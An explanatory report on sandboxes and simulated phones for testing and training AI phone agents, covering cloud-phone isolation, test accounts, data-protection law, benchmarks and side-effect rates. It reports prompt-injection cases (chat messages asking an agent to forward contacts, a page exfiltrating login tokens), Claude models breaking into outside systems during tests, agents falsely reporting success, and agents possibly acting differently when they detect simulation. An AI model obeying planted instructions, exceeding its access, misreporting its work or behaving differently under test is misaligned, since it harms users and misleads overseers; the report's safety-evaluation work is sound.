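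The agent opens WeChat on the owner's phone, searches for Zhang San, opens the chat, types the word and taps "Send". The message is harmless, but Piao and colleagues warn that the agent could access contacts and photos or trigger a payment. It could also pick the wrong Zhang San. Money transfers are a couple of taps from the text box in a WeChat chat, so a few wrong taps could start one.

In a sandbox with virtual data, the agent takes the same steps with different results:

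1. The search returns an invented Zhang San.
2. "Send" delivers the message to a server that the tester controls. Nobody else receives it, and the tester can read exactly what the agent sent.
3. If the agent starts a transfer by mistake, only a fictitious balance changes, and the tester can reset it.

Piao and colleagues say that sandboxes "redirect operations to virtual data" but don't explain how. Redirecting them is the hard part because the real WeChat app exchanges messages with Tencent's servers, which a tester can't easily replace. One solution is a mock app, which MobileGym uses. The other is to run the real WeChat with test accounts at both ends. A message to Zhang San then still passes through Tencent's servers, but Zhang San's account also belongs to the tester. Any payment made this way would involve real money.

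### Inventing the phone's owner

Data stored on the phone itself is the easiest to invent. A tester can fill the address book, add text messages and photos, and set a false location. Alibaba Cloud's *What is AgentBay?* lists simulated GPS and a simulated camera among the features of its cloud phones (phone operating systems running on remote servers). It doesn't list invented contacts, messages or balances, so customers who want these probably have to add them.

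The invented data should include situations in which agents make mistakes. For example, an address book with two contacts named Zhang San can show whether the agent chooses the wrong one. Testers can also put a made-up verification code in the inbox. If the code later appears in an outgoing message, the agent has leaked it.

Most of what people do on a phone also depends on accounts held on a company's servers. *MAS-Bench* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by using dedicated test accounts. The benchmark has 139 tasks in 11 real apps and restores the phone from a saved snapshot after each task. The snapshot resets only the phone, so if an agent adds an item to an Amazon cart, the item stays on Amazon's servers until someone removes it.

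A test account keeps the owner's history and contacts out of the test, but it can still affect strangers. An agent using one can post a real review, message a real seller or send a driver to a pickup where no one is waiting. Test accounts are also a nuisance to set up. Many services require a phone number, and Mobilerun, which provides cloud phones for agents, notes that installing an app from Google Play requires a signed-in Google account, so a tester who uses their own puts a real account in the sandbox.

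### Paying with money that doesn't exist

Payment companies offer test modes in which a purchase goes through every step without moving money. With Stripe, a developer enters a special card number and the checkout behaves as though the card were real. Google Play lets developers name testers who can buy things in an app with a test card that always works or one that always fails. A failing card is useful for checking whether an agent keeps retrying or wrongly reports that it has paid.

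Only the business that takes the payment can turn on test mode. A ride company can let an agent practise in a test version of its app, but an outside researcher can't switch the public Uber app to fake money. The researcher can instead use a mock app, stop the test before the tap that books the ride, or pay with a prepaid card. A card that holds only a few dollars limits the loss, but the app still sends a real driver.

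### How AgentBay isolates a session

Each AgentBay session runs in its own virtual machine, a computer simulated in software with its own operating system. According to Alibaba Cloud's *AgentBay Security Whitepaper*, even an attack on the core of that operating system can't reach the physical host or another customer's session. Each session also has its own files and by default can't communicate with other sessions. People and programs connect through a single gateway, using credentials that soon expire.

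Alibaba Cloud's *What is Cloud Phone MobileClaw?* describes a phone agent built on AgentBay that uses "Android container technology". Containers usually share the core of an operating system, which makes them a weaker barrier than virtual machines. The two descriptions are compatible, since a container can run inside a virtual machine, but the protection between two customers' phones depends on whether each phone has its own virtual machine.

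Customers can also restrict which apps a cloud phone may install and open. Alibaba Cloud's *Session settings* recommends a list of approved apps for any system in real use. This list identifies apps by package name, while Google's list for Gemini also checks the developer's certificate.

When a task requires a login, the agent pauses and a person takes over. The cloud phone's screen appears on the person's own device, they type the password, and the agent continues in the same session. The agent doesn't need to receive the password, but once it resumes, it can use everything in the account.

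### Network rules

Piao and colleagues describe AgentBay's network as "default-deny", meaning it blocks any connection that no rule allows. This applies to connections from outside and between sessions, but not to outgoing connections, which an agent would use to send the owner's data to a stranger. Alibaba Cloud makes customers responsible for controlling outgoing traffic. If a customer sets no rules about website addresses, a sandbox can reach any website.

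Those rules currently work only in Windows sandboxes. On a cloud phone, the customer has to block traffic by IP address, which is awkward because a large app may use many addresses that change over time.

Piao and colleagues tested AgentBay by having an agent visit a malicious page that tried to send login tokens to an attacker's server. The tokens left an ordinary Linux computer but not the AgentBay sandbox. The researchers credit the sandbox's default-deny policy, but the policy they describe elsewhere in the paper doesn't cover outgoing connections. The test may have used an extra rule, so a customer shouldn't assume that a new cloud phone would block the same attack.

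A sandbox meant to have no outside connection may still have one. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its Claude models had broken into real outside systems in four incidents during cybersecurity tests, because a misconfiguration had left internet access open although the models were told in their prompts that they had none. Anthropic's first search for such incidents, across about 141,000 transcripts, missed some, including the fourth.

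A tester should therefore check the isolation directly before starting the agent. In the WeChat example, the tester would try to reach an outside server from the sandbox and confirm that the attempt fails. The tester can also send a message and a small payment by hand, then check that both arrive only where they should.

### What remains after a session

AgentBay destroys the virtual machine when a session ends, along with any files, messages and logins stored only there. Alibaba Cloud's *Core Concepts* says a session's data disappear unless the customer sets up storage called a "Context". Its *Service support* page says that "no data is retained", but also describes an option to save user profiles and cookies, the small files that can keep someone signed in to a website.

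With saved storage, the owner doesn't have to log in every time, but a later session may start with access to real accounts or with a malicious file that an attacker persuaded the agent to save. For testing, it is safer to start each session from the same clean copy.

Other copies of the data can outlast the virtual machine even without a Context. Alibaba Cloud stores session recordings for a fee, and these would show whatever was on the screen. If another company runs the agent's model, it receives the screenshots and keeps them under its own rules. Nothing done to the cloud phone can delete a message on Zhang San's real phone.

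### Who is responsible for planted instructions

Alibaba Cloud takes responsibility for keeping sandboxes separate from one another and from its own systems. Customers are responsible for the agent's behaviour and must provide their own defences against planted instructions. Alibaba Cloud also offers no security guarantees for the logic or behaviour of agents that control a sandbox from outside.

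Suppose a chat message tells the agent to forward the contact list to an unknown number. AgentBay would keep the agent from damaging another customer's phone, but not from forwarding the list. This doesn't matter if the contacts are invented, but a customer with real contacts needs the same guardrails and confirmation requests as on an ordinary phone.

Alibaba Cloud can connect some agent services to a moderation system that blocks pornography, politically sensitive content and advertisements, but these categories don't include a polite request for a contact list.

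The division is partly reasonable because Alibaba doesn't build the customer's agent and can't know what each user has asked it to do. But the customer is usually a business, and the contacts at risk belong to that business's users. A user may see the word "sandbox" in an advertisement and assume that someone is checking for planted instructions, when that depends on the business that built the agent.

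### How good the evidence for AgentBay is

Piao and colleagues write that sandboxes provide "uniform Android/iOS simulation", but they are describing the benefits of sandboxes in general. AgentBay itself doesn't appear to offer an iPhone. The paper's list of environments includes Android but not iOS, and the only phone in Alibaba Cloud's list of ready-made systems, updated in March 2026, runs Android.

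An iPhone is much harder to provide this way, because Apple's simulator runs on Macs and can't install apps from the App Store. Glasshand's *Real iPhones & Macs for AI Agents* therefore advertises monthly rental of physical iPhones in a data centre.

The paper's figures are also weak evidence, because it is unclear whether they come from real tests. Its list of contributions describes the evaluation as "with hypothetical data", but later sections present the numbers as measurements. The label could mean that the researchers used invented data in real tests, or that the numbers themselves are illustrative.

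Even if these results are accurate, they provide little evidence about phones. The security tests compared AgentBay with a Linux computer, and the tests of human takeover used the Chrome browser. In the takeover tests, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 read text behind floating adverts in 27% of attempts alone and 97% with a person's help. Its success rate on CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, rose from 64% to 95%. The paper reports this gain of 31 percentage points as a 48% improvement. These gains are unsurprising, since people can generally close adverts and solve CAPTCHAs.

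In another test, the same web agent attempted 14 easy tasks, once on a physical computer and once in AgentBay. It completed five (35.71%) on the computer and six (42.86%) in AgentBay. A difference of one task could easily be luck, though Piao and colleagues conclude that AgentBay is friendlier to agents.

The basic isolation is more credible than these results. Cloud companies have long used virtual machines to separate their customers, and destroying a virtual machine after use is a well-understood way to remove its contents. The claims about virtual data have much less support, since none of the paper's tests involved a phone, an invented contact or a fictitious balance.

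### Signing in to a real account

A cloud phone loses most of its protection when the owner signs in to a real account, because it is the same account the owner uses on their own phone. Once the owner logs in to WeChat, for example, the agent can message the owner's friends and, if the account has a payment card, spend the owner's money.

| Agent's mistake | Owner's own phone | Cloud phone with the owner's account | Sandbox with virtual data |
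|---|---|---|---|
| Resets the phone | Owner may lose photos and files | Owner loses only what was on the cloud phone | Tester restores a copy |
| Sends a message to the wrong person | A real person receives it | A real person receives it | The tester's server receives it |
| Pays the wrong person | Real money moves | Real money moves | A fictitious balance changes |
| Changes the account's recovery address | Owner may lose the account | Owner may lose the account | Tester resets the account |

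Moving the agent to a cloud phone doesn't make a mistaken message, payment or change of recovery address less harmful, because all three take effect on a company's servers. Gemini's virtual window has the same limitation.

A cloud phone still protects whatever the owner leaves off it. If the owner signs in only to a ride app, the agent can't open their photos or read a verification code sent to their real phone. The owner has to read the code and decide whether to pass it on, which is a useful check. Glasshand removes this check for customers who add a phone plan with text messaging, because the rented iPhone can then receive verification texts itself. It also invites customers to sign in to iCloud so that agents can use their contacts, messages and files. Glasshand erases the phone when the customer gives it up, but the phone stays signed in until then.

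Z.ai, the Chinese company behind the phone agent AutoGLM, moved its agent to a cloud phone in 2025. AutoGLM's developers say they didn't want it to act recklessly "on a user's real phone or personal WeChat", and that sensitive data "remains strictly isolated". The isolation claim is true of data that never reach the cloud phone. But Yicai Global's *China’s Zhipu Unveils World’s First Mobile Agent, Turning Phones Into AI Assistants* describes the agent ordering 20 bubble teas with a discount coupon and stopping at the payment stage. Such an order normally requires a real account with a delivery address.

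Science and Technology Daily (2025), a Chinese newspaper, listed account security and permission to use private data among the problems that AutoGLM and its competitors had yet to solve. The *AutoGLM* entry in the AI Agent Index, a public catalogue of AI agents, notes that users take over from the agent to enter passwords. The index's compilers found no documentation of how Z.ai contains the agent and no evaluation of its risks.

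For errands, a separate account is a practical compromise. The owner could open a second ride account for the agent, pay with a prepaid card holding $50, and leave out their home address and past trips. The agent could still book the wrong car, but it couldn't spend more than the card holds unless the company let the account run up a debt. A separate account also works for takeaway meals, but not for messages to friends, who expect to hear from the owner's usual account.

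### Whether a sandbox satisfies data-protection law

Piao and colleagues also say that sandboxes comply with the GDPR (the European Union's data-protection law) and the CCPA (California's consumer privacy law) "by limiting scope". Both laws require data minimisation. Under the GDPR, personal data must be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose. The CCPA requires a business's collection, use, retention and sharing of personal information to be "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to its purpose.

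The claim is strongest for testing with invented people. A company that wants to know whether its agent can send "hello" doesn't need anyone's real address book, so using one would be hard to justify. Data about a person who doesn't exist aren't personal data, so the rule doesn't restrict them. This holds only if the contacts are entirely invented. If the company copies a real address book and changes only the names, the phone numbers still identify people and the law still applies.

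On a real errand, the agent has to reach the real Zhang San, so it needs his name and the message but not the rest of the chat list. Moving WeChat to a cloud phone doesn't reduce what its screenshots reveal about other people. It can also spread the data further, because the cloud provider handles them in addition to the agent's developer and the company running the model. Under the GDPR, the developer generally needs a contract with each company that processes the data on its behalf and must follow extra rules if the data leave Europe.

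Minimisation requires selecting data before the agent receives them. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) proposes that one long-lived agent keep the user's profile and create a disposable agent for each task. A filter between them passes on only what the task needs. The disposable agent ends with the task, so an instruction planted in it can't affect the next task. In the WeChat example, the disposable agent would receive Zhang San's name and the word "hello". The design depends on information arriving in pieces that a filter can approve or withhold. A phone's screen shows everything at once, so a phone agent would also need masking like CAPED's.

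Deleting a session helps the agent's developer comply with another GDPR rule, which forbids keeping personal data in identifiable form for longer than necessary. But this removes only the copy on the cloud phone. The developer must also deal with session recordings, saved storage and screenshots sent to the model's provider.

Private individuals are mostly exempt from the GDPR when they use an agent for purely personal purposes, such as messaging a friend, but the companies that supply the agent and the cloud phone are not. The CCPA applies mainly to larger businesses and those that trade heavily in personal information.

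Alibaba Cloud lists many security and privacy certifications, including one for protecting personal data in the cloud, but these concern how Alibaba runs its own service. The same document makes customers responsible for protecting data in the sandbox and for ensuring that their agents' actions meet compliance requirements. A business that gives its agent a whole address book to send one message can therefore break the minimisation rule even if the sandbox is perfectly isolated.

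## Simulated phones for training and testing agents

To find out how often an agent messages the wrong person, a developer has to let it send many messages and check where each one went. Training takes even more attempts, because an agent that learns by trial and error makes many mistakes. Developers can't safely do this on an owner's phone, so they use simulated phones. Some are emulators that run the real Android system, and others only imitate what a phone shows on its screen.

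### Why real apps are hard to test with

Suppose a tester wants an agent to send "hello" to Zhang San on WeChat a hundred times, with the phone in the same condition at the start of each attempt. The tester has to know and control the app's state, which is everything it has stored, such as contacts, messages and balances. Wu and colleagues, who built MobileGym, explain why this is difficult with everyday apps.

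Reading the state is hard because ADB and the accessibility tree show little of what WeChat has stored. Setting it is also hard because some of the data is on Tencent's servers, so the tester can't simply add a second Zhang San with a long chat history or restore everything after a run. Copying the phone a hundred times would mean copying the account as well. And the tester can't undo sending a message once a real person has received it.

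A model can judge the result from screenshots instead, but it makes too many errors for some purposes. Wu and colleagues used Qwen3.6-Plus to judge whether an agent had succeeded in 118 runs on a real phone. A manual review found 12 wrong verdicts, and GPT-5.4 also got 12 wrong. When about one verdict in ten is wrong, a tester would struggle to measure a mistake that agents make in one run out of twenty.

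Android's settings menus also differ between manufacturers, and app companies often change their apps' screens, sometimes for only some users. MobileBench-OL, a benchmark with 1,080 tasks in 80 Chinese apps, runs on physical phones and checks results by looking for particular elements on the screen. Wu and colleagues point out that an unexpected pop-up or a minor update can break these checks, so an agent may fail a test because the app has changed.

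Alibaba's team handles these problems with a large system for managing its physical phones, which few research groups could afford. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* describes software that tracks whether each phone, app and account is working and takes faulty ones out of use until a person has inspected them. On the team's real-phone benchmark, five model judges vote on whether each run succeeded, failed because of the agent, or failed for another reason, such as a network error. The vote matched expert labels in 92.8% of 666 runs.

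### Emulators, mock apps and browser imitations

AndroidWorld's emulator lets a program check the result of a task directly, but each copy of the emulator needs a lot of memory and can't be reset perfectly. Before a task, AndroidWorld restores saved copies of the apps' files without restarting the phone. This doesn't reset anything an app keeps in working memory or on a company's server, so the benchmark mostly uses system tools and simple open-source apps. The emulator also runs only one version of Android, without phone manufacturers' changes.

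*MobileWorld* (2025) adds apps that need a server, but replaces commercial services with open-source ones that the testers run themselves. For example, Mattermost stands in for the workplace chat app Slack. The testers control the server, so a program can check its database to see whether a message arrived. However, an agent that can use Mattermost may still have trouble using Slack.

For *PhoneWorld*, Liu, Lai and colleagues (2026) instead built mock Android apps that imitate 34 consumer apps, starting from screenshots and recordings of the real apps in use.

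1. A model sorts the screenshots from each app into about 25 to 30 types of page, such as search results or a profile.
2. The researchers count how often each page appears and which page follows it. They also record what each important action changes. Tapping "favourite", for example, should add an item to the user's collection.
3. A coding agent writes the mock app, starting with the most visited pages, then tests and repairs it. People check the finished version.
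4. Software creates tasks from the app's content, each with a program that checks the agent's answer or looks for the right records in the app's database.

A reset restores the database to its starting point. The mock apps still run in an emulator, so they don't avoid its cost.

MobileGym simulates a phone inside a web browser instead of running Android. It has 12 everyday apps, such as WeChat, Alipay and Spotify, and 16 system apps. This works because the agent receives only screenshots and returns taps, swipes and text. Building all 28 apps took about 60 person-days, with coding agents doing much of the programming. *APPSim-Bench* (2026) describes building simulated shopping, travel, food delivery and messaging apps in a similar way, with people correcting the coding agents' work.

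| Environment | How it works | Apps | Memory per copy | Start-up time | What a program can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | Emulator with system and open-source apps | 20 | About 4.5 GB | About 78 s | App files, databases and settings |
| MobileWorld | Emulator with servers run by the testers | 20 | At least 4.5 GB | – | App and server databases |
| PhoneWorld | Mock apps in an emulator | 34 | – | – | Answers and database records |
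| MobileGym | Imitation phone in a browser | 28 | About 0.4 GB | About 3 s | Everything the agent can change |

The memory and start-up figures come from Wu and colleagues. They measured AndroidWorld without hardware acceleration, and it usually starts faster with it. They did not measure MobileWorld, but it is built on AndroidWorld's emulator and so needs at least as much memory.

The difference in memory matters most for training, which needs many phones at once. MobileGym ran 256 copies on one server with about 100 GB of memory and finished its whole benchmark in about six minutes. MAI-UI used ten servers with a total of 3,840 GB to run 512 emulators. Alibaba's team has since reduced the resources needed to run real Android by rebuilding MobileWorld's environment to use containers instead of emulators. Its training system can now run up to 10,000 simulated environments at once, including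 computers and web browsers.

### How MobileGym stores a phone's state

MobileGym divides the phone's contents into layers. The largest holds public content that the agent can't change, such as posts, products and maps. A much smaller layer holds the user's data, including messages, orders and app settings. Another holds the phone's state, such as its network connection and volume.

An app draws each screen by combining these layers. If the agent likes a post, the like goes into the user's layer and the post in the public layer doesn't change. MobileGym therefore saves only the parts that can change, as JSON, a plain-text format of names and values.

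- **Setting up a test.** The tester edits the text to add two contacts with similar names, change a balance or switch on airplane mode.
- **Resetting.** After the run, MobileGym loads the original text back into the apps within milliseconds. This undoes everything the agent did, including transfers and account deletions.
- **Copying.** The tester loads the same text into several browsers, so that several attempts start from identical phones.
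- **Comparing.** A program compares the text from before and after the run and lists every difference.

Some tasks, such as "What is the temperature in Beijing?", ask a question and don't change anything on the phone that a program could check. For these, the agent enters its answer in a form with a separate box for each value, so a program can compare each value with the correct one without having to interpret a sentence.

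### A completed task with an unwanted message

Suppose the user asks the agent to send "hello" to Zhang San, and the address book also contains a Zhang Shan. The agent opens Zhang Shan's chat by mistake and sends "hello". It then notices the wrong name, goes back, sends "hello" to Zhang San and reports that it has finished.

| Part of the phone's state | Before | After | Did the task call for this change? |
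|---|---|---|---|
| Messages sent to Zhang San | 12 | 13 | Yes |
| Messages sent to Zhang Shan | 5 | 6 | No |
| Alipay balance | 500 yuan | 500 yuan | No change |

A program that checks only for the new message to Zhang San would give the agent full marks, and so would a person looking at the last screenshot, which shows "hello" in the right chat. MobileGym's comparison finds two differences. It sets aside the one the task called for and records the other as a side effect.

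The comparison works only if the task's list of permitted changes is correct. For example, opening a chat may mark its messages as read, which the agent can't avoid. If the list omits this harmless change, MobileGym will count it as a side effect. To find such errors, Wu and colleagues had people carry out every task from start to finish.

A before-and-after comparison can also miss an action that the agent later reversed. If the agent had deleted the message to Zhang Shan before finishing, the two states might match, although on a real phone Zhang Shan could already have read it. A tester would have to compare the state after every step to catch this.

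In *How GUI Agents Fail*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) followed agents step by step through 3,718 runs on physical Android phones. In 51.24% of the successful runs, the agent left the path to its goal or went in a loop at least once. Most of these detours were probably harmless, but a tester who checks only the final state can't identify the harmful ones.

### How often agents caused side effects

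Wu and colleagues tested nine models on 256 MobileGym tasks. The side-effect rate is the share of all runs in which the model made at least one change the task didn't call for. The last column is the success rate divided by the side-effect rate.

| Model | Tasks completed | Runs with a side effect | Completed tasks per run with a side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.8% | 5.5% | 10.7 |
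| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 52.0% | 4.7% | 11.1 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 45.7% | 14.5% | 3.2 |
| AutoGLM-Phone-9B | 20.0% | 12.6% | 1.6 |
| UI-Venus-1.5-8B | 15.4% | 7.7% | 2.0 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 15.1% | 14.1% | 1.1 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 13.8% | 11.0% | 1.3 |
| Step-GUI-4B | 12.9% | 7.6% | 1.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 9.4% | 10.0% | 0.9 |

More capable models did not always cause fewer side effects. Qwen3.6-Plus completed nearly half of the tasks but made unwanted changes most often, in 37 of 256 runs. Doubao was only slightly more successful but made unwanted changes in 12 runs. Among the smaller models, GUI-Owl and UI-Venus had almost the same success rate, but GUI-Owl caused side effects nearly twice as often.

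A low side-effect rate, like a low attack rate, can mean that an agent did very little. The last column partly corrects for this, and the two most successful models are far ahead in it. On these tasks, Qwen3-VL-4B had slightly more runs with unwanted changes than completed tasks.

The rates don't show how serious the side effects were. MobileGym counts a changed alarm and an unwanted bank transfer equally, so an agent with a rate of 5% could be more dangerous than one with a rate of 10%.

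The success rates also depend on more than the model. *Trace2World* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports 31.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro on MobileGym, little more than half of the figure in the table. Different prompts or action formats may explain the gap. The paper also lists 52.7% for UI-Venus-2-9B, a newer version of the small model that scores 15.4% in the table. Small models have improved, and their side-effect rates may have changed too.

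### From MobileGym to a real phone

To see whether practice in a simulator helps on a real phone, Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-4B, the weakest of the nine models, with reinforcement learning. They used 160 MobileGym tasks that were not in the test. The model attempted each task eight times from identical copies of the phone, and training favoured whatever it had done in the better attempts. The reward for an attempt was roughly

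$$r = p \times 0.8^{s} \times 0.8^{f} \times 0.5^{u}$$

Here $p$ is the share of the task's checks that the agent passed. The exponent $s$ is 1 if the agent reached the goal but caused a side effect, $f$ is 1 if it wrongly reported success, and $u$ is 1 if it reached the goal but gave up or kept going when it should have stopped. Each exponent is 0 if its condition isn't met.

The penalty for side effects is mild. The unwanted message to Zhang Shan or an unwanted transfer would reduce the reward by a fifth. An agent that finished the task but caused harm would still receive a higher reward than one that stopped halfway without causing any. A developer concerned mainly with safety would probably want to penalize unwanted messages and payments more than changed settings.

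Training raised the model's success rate on the 256 test tasks from 9.4% to 22.2%. The researchers then tried some of these tasks on a Redmi Note 12 Turbo, an ordinary Android phone. They chose tasks based on the model's results in the simulator and left out most of the 189 that it usually failed both before and after training. They could run 59 of the remaining 67 tasks on the phone.

On those 59 tasks, success rose from 32.2% to 72.9% on the real phone and from 33.9% to 76.7% in the simulator, so 95.1% of the improvement carried over to the real phone. The way the tasks were selected makes the improvement look much larger than it was across the whole benchmark, but it doesn't explain why the phone and simulator results are so close. The researchers also tried 15 of the tasks that the model usually failed, and it failed all of them on the phone.

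In one task on the real phone, the model had to post in a Reddit community that requires a tag on every post. Before training, it tapped the greyed-out "Post" button until it ran out of steps. After training, it tapped the button twice, then added the required tag and published the post. Its training had not included this requirement, so it seems to have learned something more general than the layout of MobileGym's apps.

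The researchers left out the other eight tasks because they could not run them safely or fairly. Three would have permanently changed an account, and one would have used up something they couldn't restore. The remaining four needed a starting state they couldn't recreate, such as an invented history of meetings. The result is good evidence that ordinary skills carry over, but it provides no evidence about irreversible actions. It also compares only success rates, so it doesn't show whether side-effect rates on a real phone would match those in the simulator.

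### Training on real and mock apps together

Tang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Open Models for Agentic Phone Use*, tested whether training on PhoneWorld's mock apps adds anything to training on real ones. They first trained a 4-billion-parameter model on recorded examples from both. They then gave two copies of the model the same amount of reinforcement learning, one using only real apps and the other with its attempts split equally between real and mock apps.

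People judged the results of 150 tasks run on real phones. A third of the tasks used one app, a third used several, and a third used mini-programs inside WeChat.

| Training | One app | Several apps | Mini-programs | All 150 tasks | AndroidWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded examples only | 34% | 22% | 54% | 36.67% | 60.3% |
| Then practice on real apps | 54% | 20% | 48% | 40.67% | 77.2% |
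| Then practice on real and mock apps | 62% | 18% | 56% | 45.33% | 83.2% |

The agent did best overall after mixed practice, but it completed only seven more of the 150 real-phone tasks than after practice on real apps alone. That difference could be due to chance, although results on AndroidWorld also improved. Results on tasks that used several apps did not improve, probably because most of PhoneWorld's practice tasks stay within one app.

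Mixed practice did no worse overall. This matters as much for safety, because the agent made half of its attempts in apps where a mistake couldn't affect a real person.

However, mock apps don't seem able to replace all other training data. Liu and colleagues trained another model on about 36,000 recorded steps. When all the steps came from AndroidWorld, the model completed 56.9% of AndroidWorld's tasks. Replacing 10,000 of them with steps from PhoneWorld raised this to 71.6%, but replacing all of them reduced it to 46.6%.

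Agents also do better when the same amount of training data comes from more apps. Liu and colleagues found that taking 10,000 PhoneWorld steps from 34 apps instead of 5 raised success on AndroidWorld from 61.2% to 71.6%. *OpenMobile-2* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect with emulators. Taking 2,000 recorded runs from 53 apps instead of 15 raised success in unfamiliar apps from 60.7% to 67.5%.

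Yan and colleagues also added 35 more imitations of commercial apps to MobileGym. In their version, the agent can copy text from one app to another or move from a shop to a payment app, as on a real phone. They trained a model with 27 billion parameters on runs from these apps and from emulators, and its success on SPA-Bench, a real-phone benchmark, rose from 31.9% to 59.6%. The simulated apps don't explain the whole gain, because most of the training consisted of imitating successful runs by Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model.

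### When a mock app behaves differently from the real one

An agent trained on a mock app can learn the wrong behavior even if the app looks right. Liu and colleagues compared four of their mock apps with the originals, giving more weight to the pages people visited most. The mock apps could display 97.7% of the visited pages but had working functions for only 73.0%. In one app, functions worked for only 51.0% of the visited pages.

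A function that works differently in a mock app is harder to notice than one that is missing. Wang and colleagues show this with the Chinese delivery app Meituan. In the real app, tapping "Disable quick pay" opens a confirmation screen before anything changes. In a mock app they built with their own version of PhoneWorld's method, the same tap turned quick pay off at once. The mock app still passed its test, which checked only that quick pay was off at the end.

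An agent trained on this mock app might stop after the first tap and leave quick pay on. The opposite error would be more dangerous. If a mock bank app always asked for confirmation after "Send" and the real one didn't, the agent could learn that it can safely tap "Send" before checking the amount. The real app would then transfer the money immediately.

Wang and colleagues therefore check each mock app against recordings of the real one. A program repeats every recorded task in the mock app and compares what happens, both during the task and at the end, with the recording. If something differs, a coding agent can repair the mock app but can't change the description of how the real one behaves.

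To measure the benefit, the researchers trained one group of agents in mock apps that had passed this check and another in mock apps whose builders had checked them only against their own understanding of the app. They then gave both groups the same 100 tasks in the simulator and on real phones.

| How the mock apps were checked | Improvement in the simulator | Improvement on real phones | Share kept |
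|---|---|---|---|
| Against recordings of the real app | 16.7 points | 15.7 points | 94.0% |
| Against the builders' own understanding | 17.7 points | 9.7 points | 54.7% |

Agents improved slightly more in the less accurate mock apps, so a developer who looked only at simulator results would have preferred those apps. Here too, the researchers left irreversible actions out of the real-phone tests.

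### What simulated phones leave out

MobileGym imitates what an app shows on the screen, but not what the company behind the app does. Wu and colleagues say it leaves out things such as live recommendations, fraud checks, sudden delays and policy changes on a company's servers, unless someone programs them in. An agent trained in MobileGym's WeChat would therefore have had no practice with the warnings and logouts that Doubao's first users met in the real one.

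Adverts and pop-ups are also missing or predictable. MobileGym lets testers add them, along with fraudulent messages, but leaves experiments with them to future work. The published side-effect rates therefore come from a simulated phone with few unexpected interruptions and no attempts to deceive the agent.

Real phones interrupt an agent much more often than simulated ones. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* mentions expired logins, permission requests, CAPTCHAs and network failures, and notes that frequent pop-ups in Chinese apps make some sequences of screens impossible to reproduce in a sandbox. The *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026) adds that real apps have more complicated accounts, pages and business rules than simulated apps.

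Some of these differences affect safety directly. An agent that has never seen an expired login might type a password into whatever box appears, including one on a fake login page. A network failure just after a payment can make an agent think it should pay again, and an agent that has practised only on a fast, reliable simulator has had no reason to learn to check whether the first payment went through.

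Many banking and payment apps check whether they are running on a genuine phone and may not open in an emulator. Google offers developers a service for this check. Testers therefore usually need a physical phone and a real account to see how an agent behaves in a real bank's app. They can use a mock app instead, but then they see only how the agent behaves in an imitation.

Tests on real phones also leave out dangerous actions. Alibaba's real-phone benchmark avoids tasks that depend on a particular bank card, shopping cart or past order, because testers can't reliably restore them. When Zhang and colleagues had an agent explore apps to prepare their tests, they required it to stop at payments, orders and permission changes. So although researchers can study payments repeatedly in simulators, they have very little evidence on whether the results hold on real phones.

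Even for ordinary tasks, a simulated phone may not show which model is best on a real one. Among six general-purpose models in the *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report*, Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked fifth on MobileWorld (58.1%) but second on Alibaba's real-phone benchmark (86.2%). The two benchmarks use different apps and tasks, so the difference in rank doesn't show that either is wrong. But a company that chose its agent by MobileWorld score alone could easily miss a better one for its customers' phones.

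### iPhones

AndroidWorld, MobileWorld and PhoneWorld all run Android, and MobileGym imitates it. *iOSWorld* (2026) introduces a benchmark for iPhone agents that emphasizes tasks that depend on the user's personal information. No one seems to have published a test of whether training on a simulated iPhone improves an agent's performance on a real one.

The results for Android may carry over in part to iPhones, since many apps look similar on both systems. But iPhones have different permission screens, notifications and ways of moving between apps, and an agent could easily approve or open the wrong thing when using them. A browser-based imitation of an iPhone would avoid the limits of Apple's own simulator, but its developers would still have to show that it behaves like the real phone.

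### Whether agents act differently when they notice the simulation

Simulated phones contain clues that they aren't real. Liu and colleagues label some of their apps "Mock" in the version they plan to share with other researchers. MobileGym has an app for submitting test answers, which no ordinary phone has. Missing adverts and slightly wrong icons are subtler clues.

An agent that noticed these clues might act more carefully because it suspected a test, which would make it look safer than it is, or less carefully because it assumed no real money was at stake. Mistaking a real phone for a simulated one would be worse, and Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents show that models can make this kind of mistake.

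Direct evidence on phone agents seems to be lacking. In MobileGym's real-phone test, success rates on the phone and in the simulator differed by only 1.7 percentage points before training and 3.8 afterwards, which suggests the model was about equally able in both. But it was a small model doing ordinary tasks, and a more capable one might treat a payment differently if it believed the money was real.

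This would be fairly easy to test with MobileGym because it can copy a simulated phone. A researcher could give an agent the same risky payment task on two identical phones, tell it that one is simulated, and compare how often it pays, refuses or asks for confirmation on each. The researcher could then repeat the task on a physical phone with a test account and a few dollars on a prepaid card.
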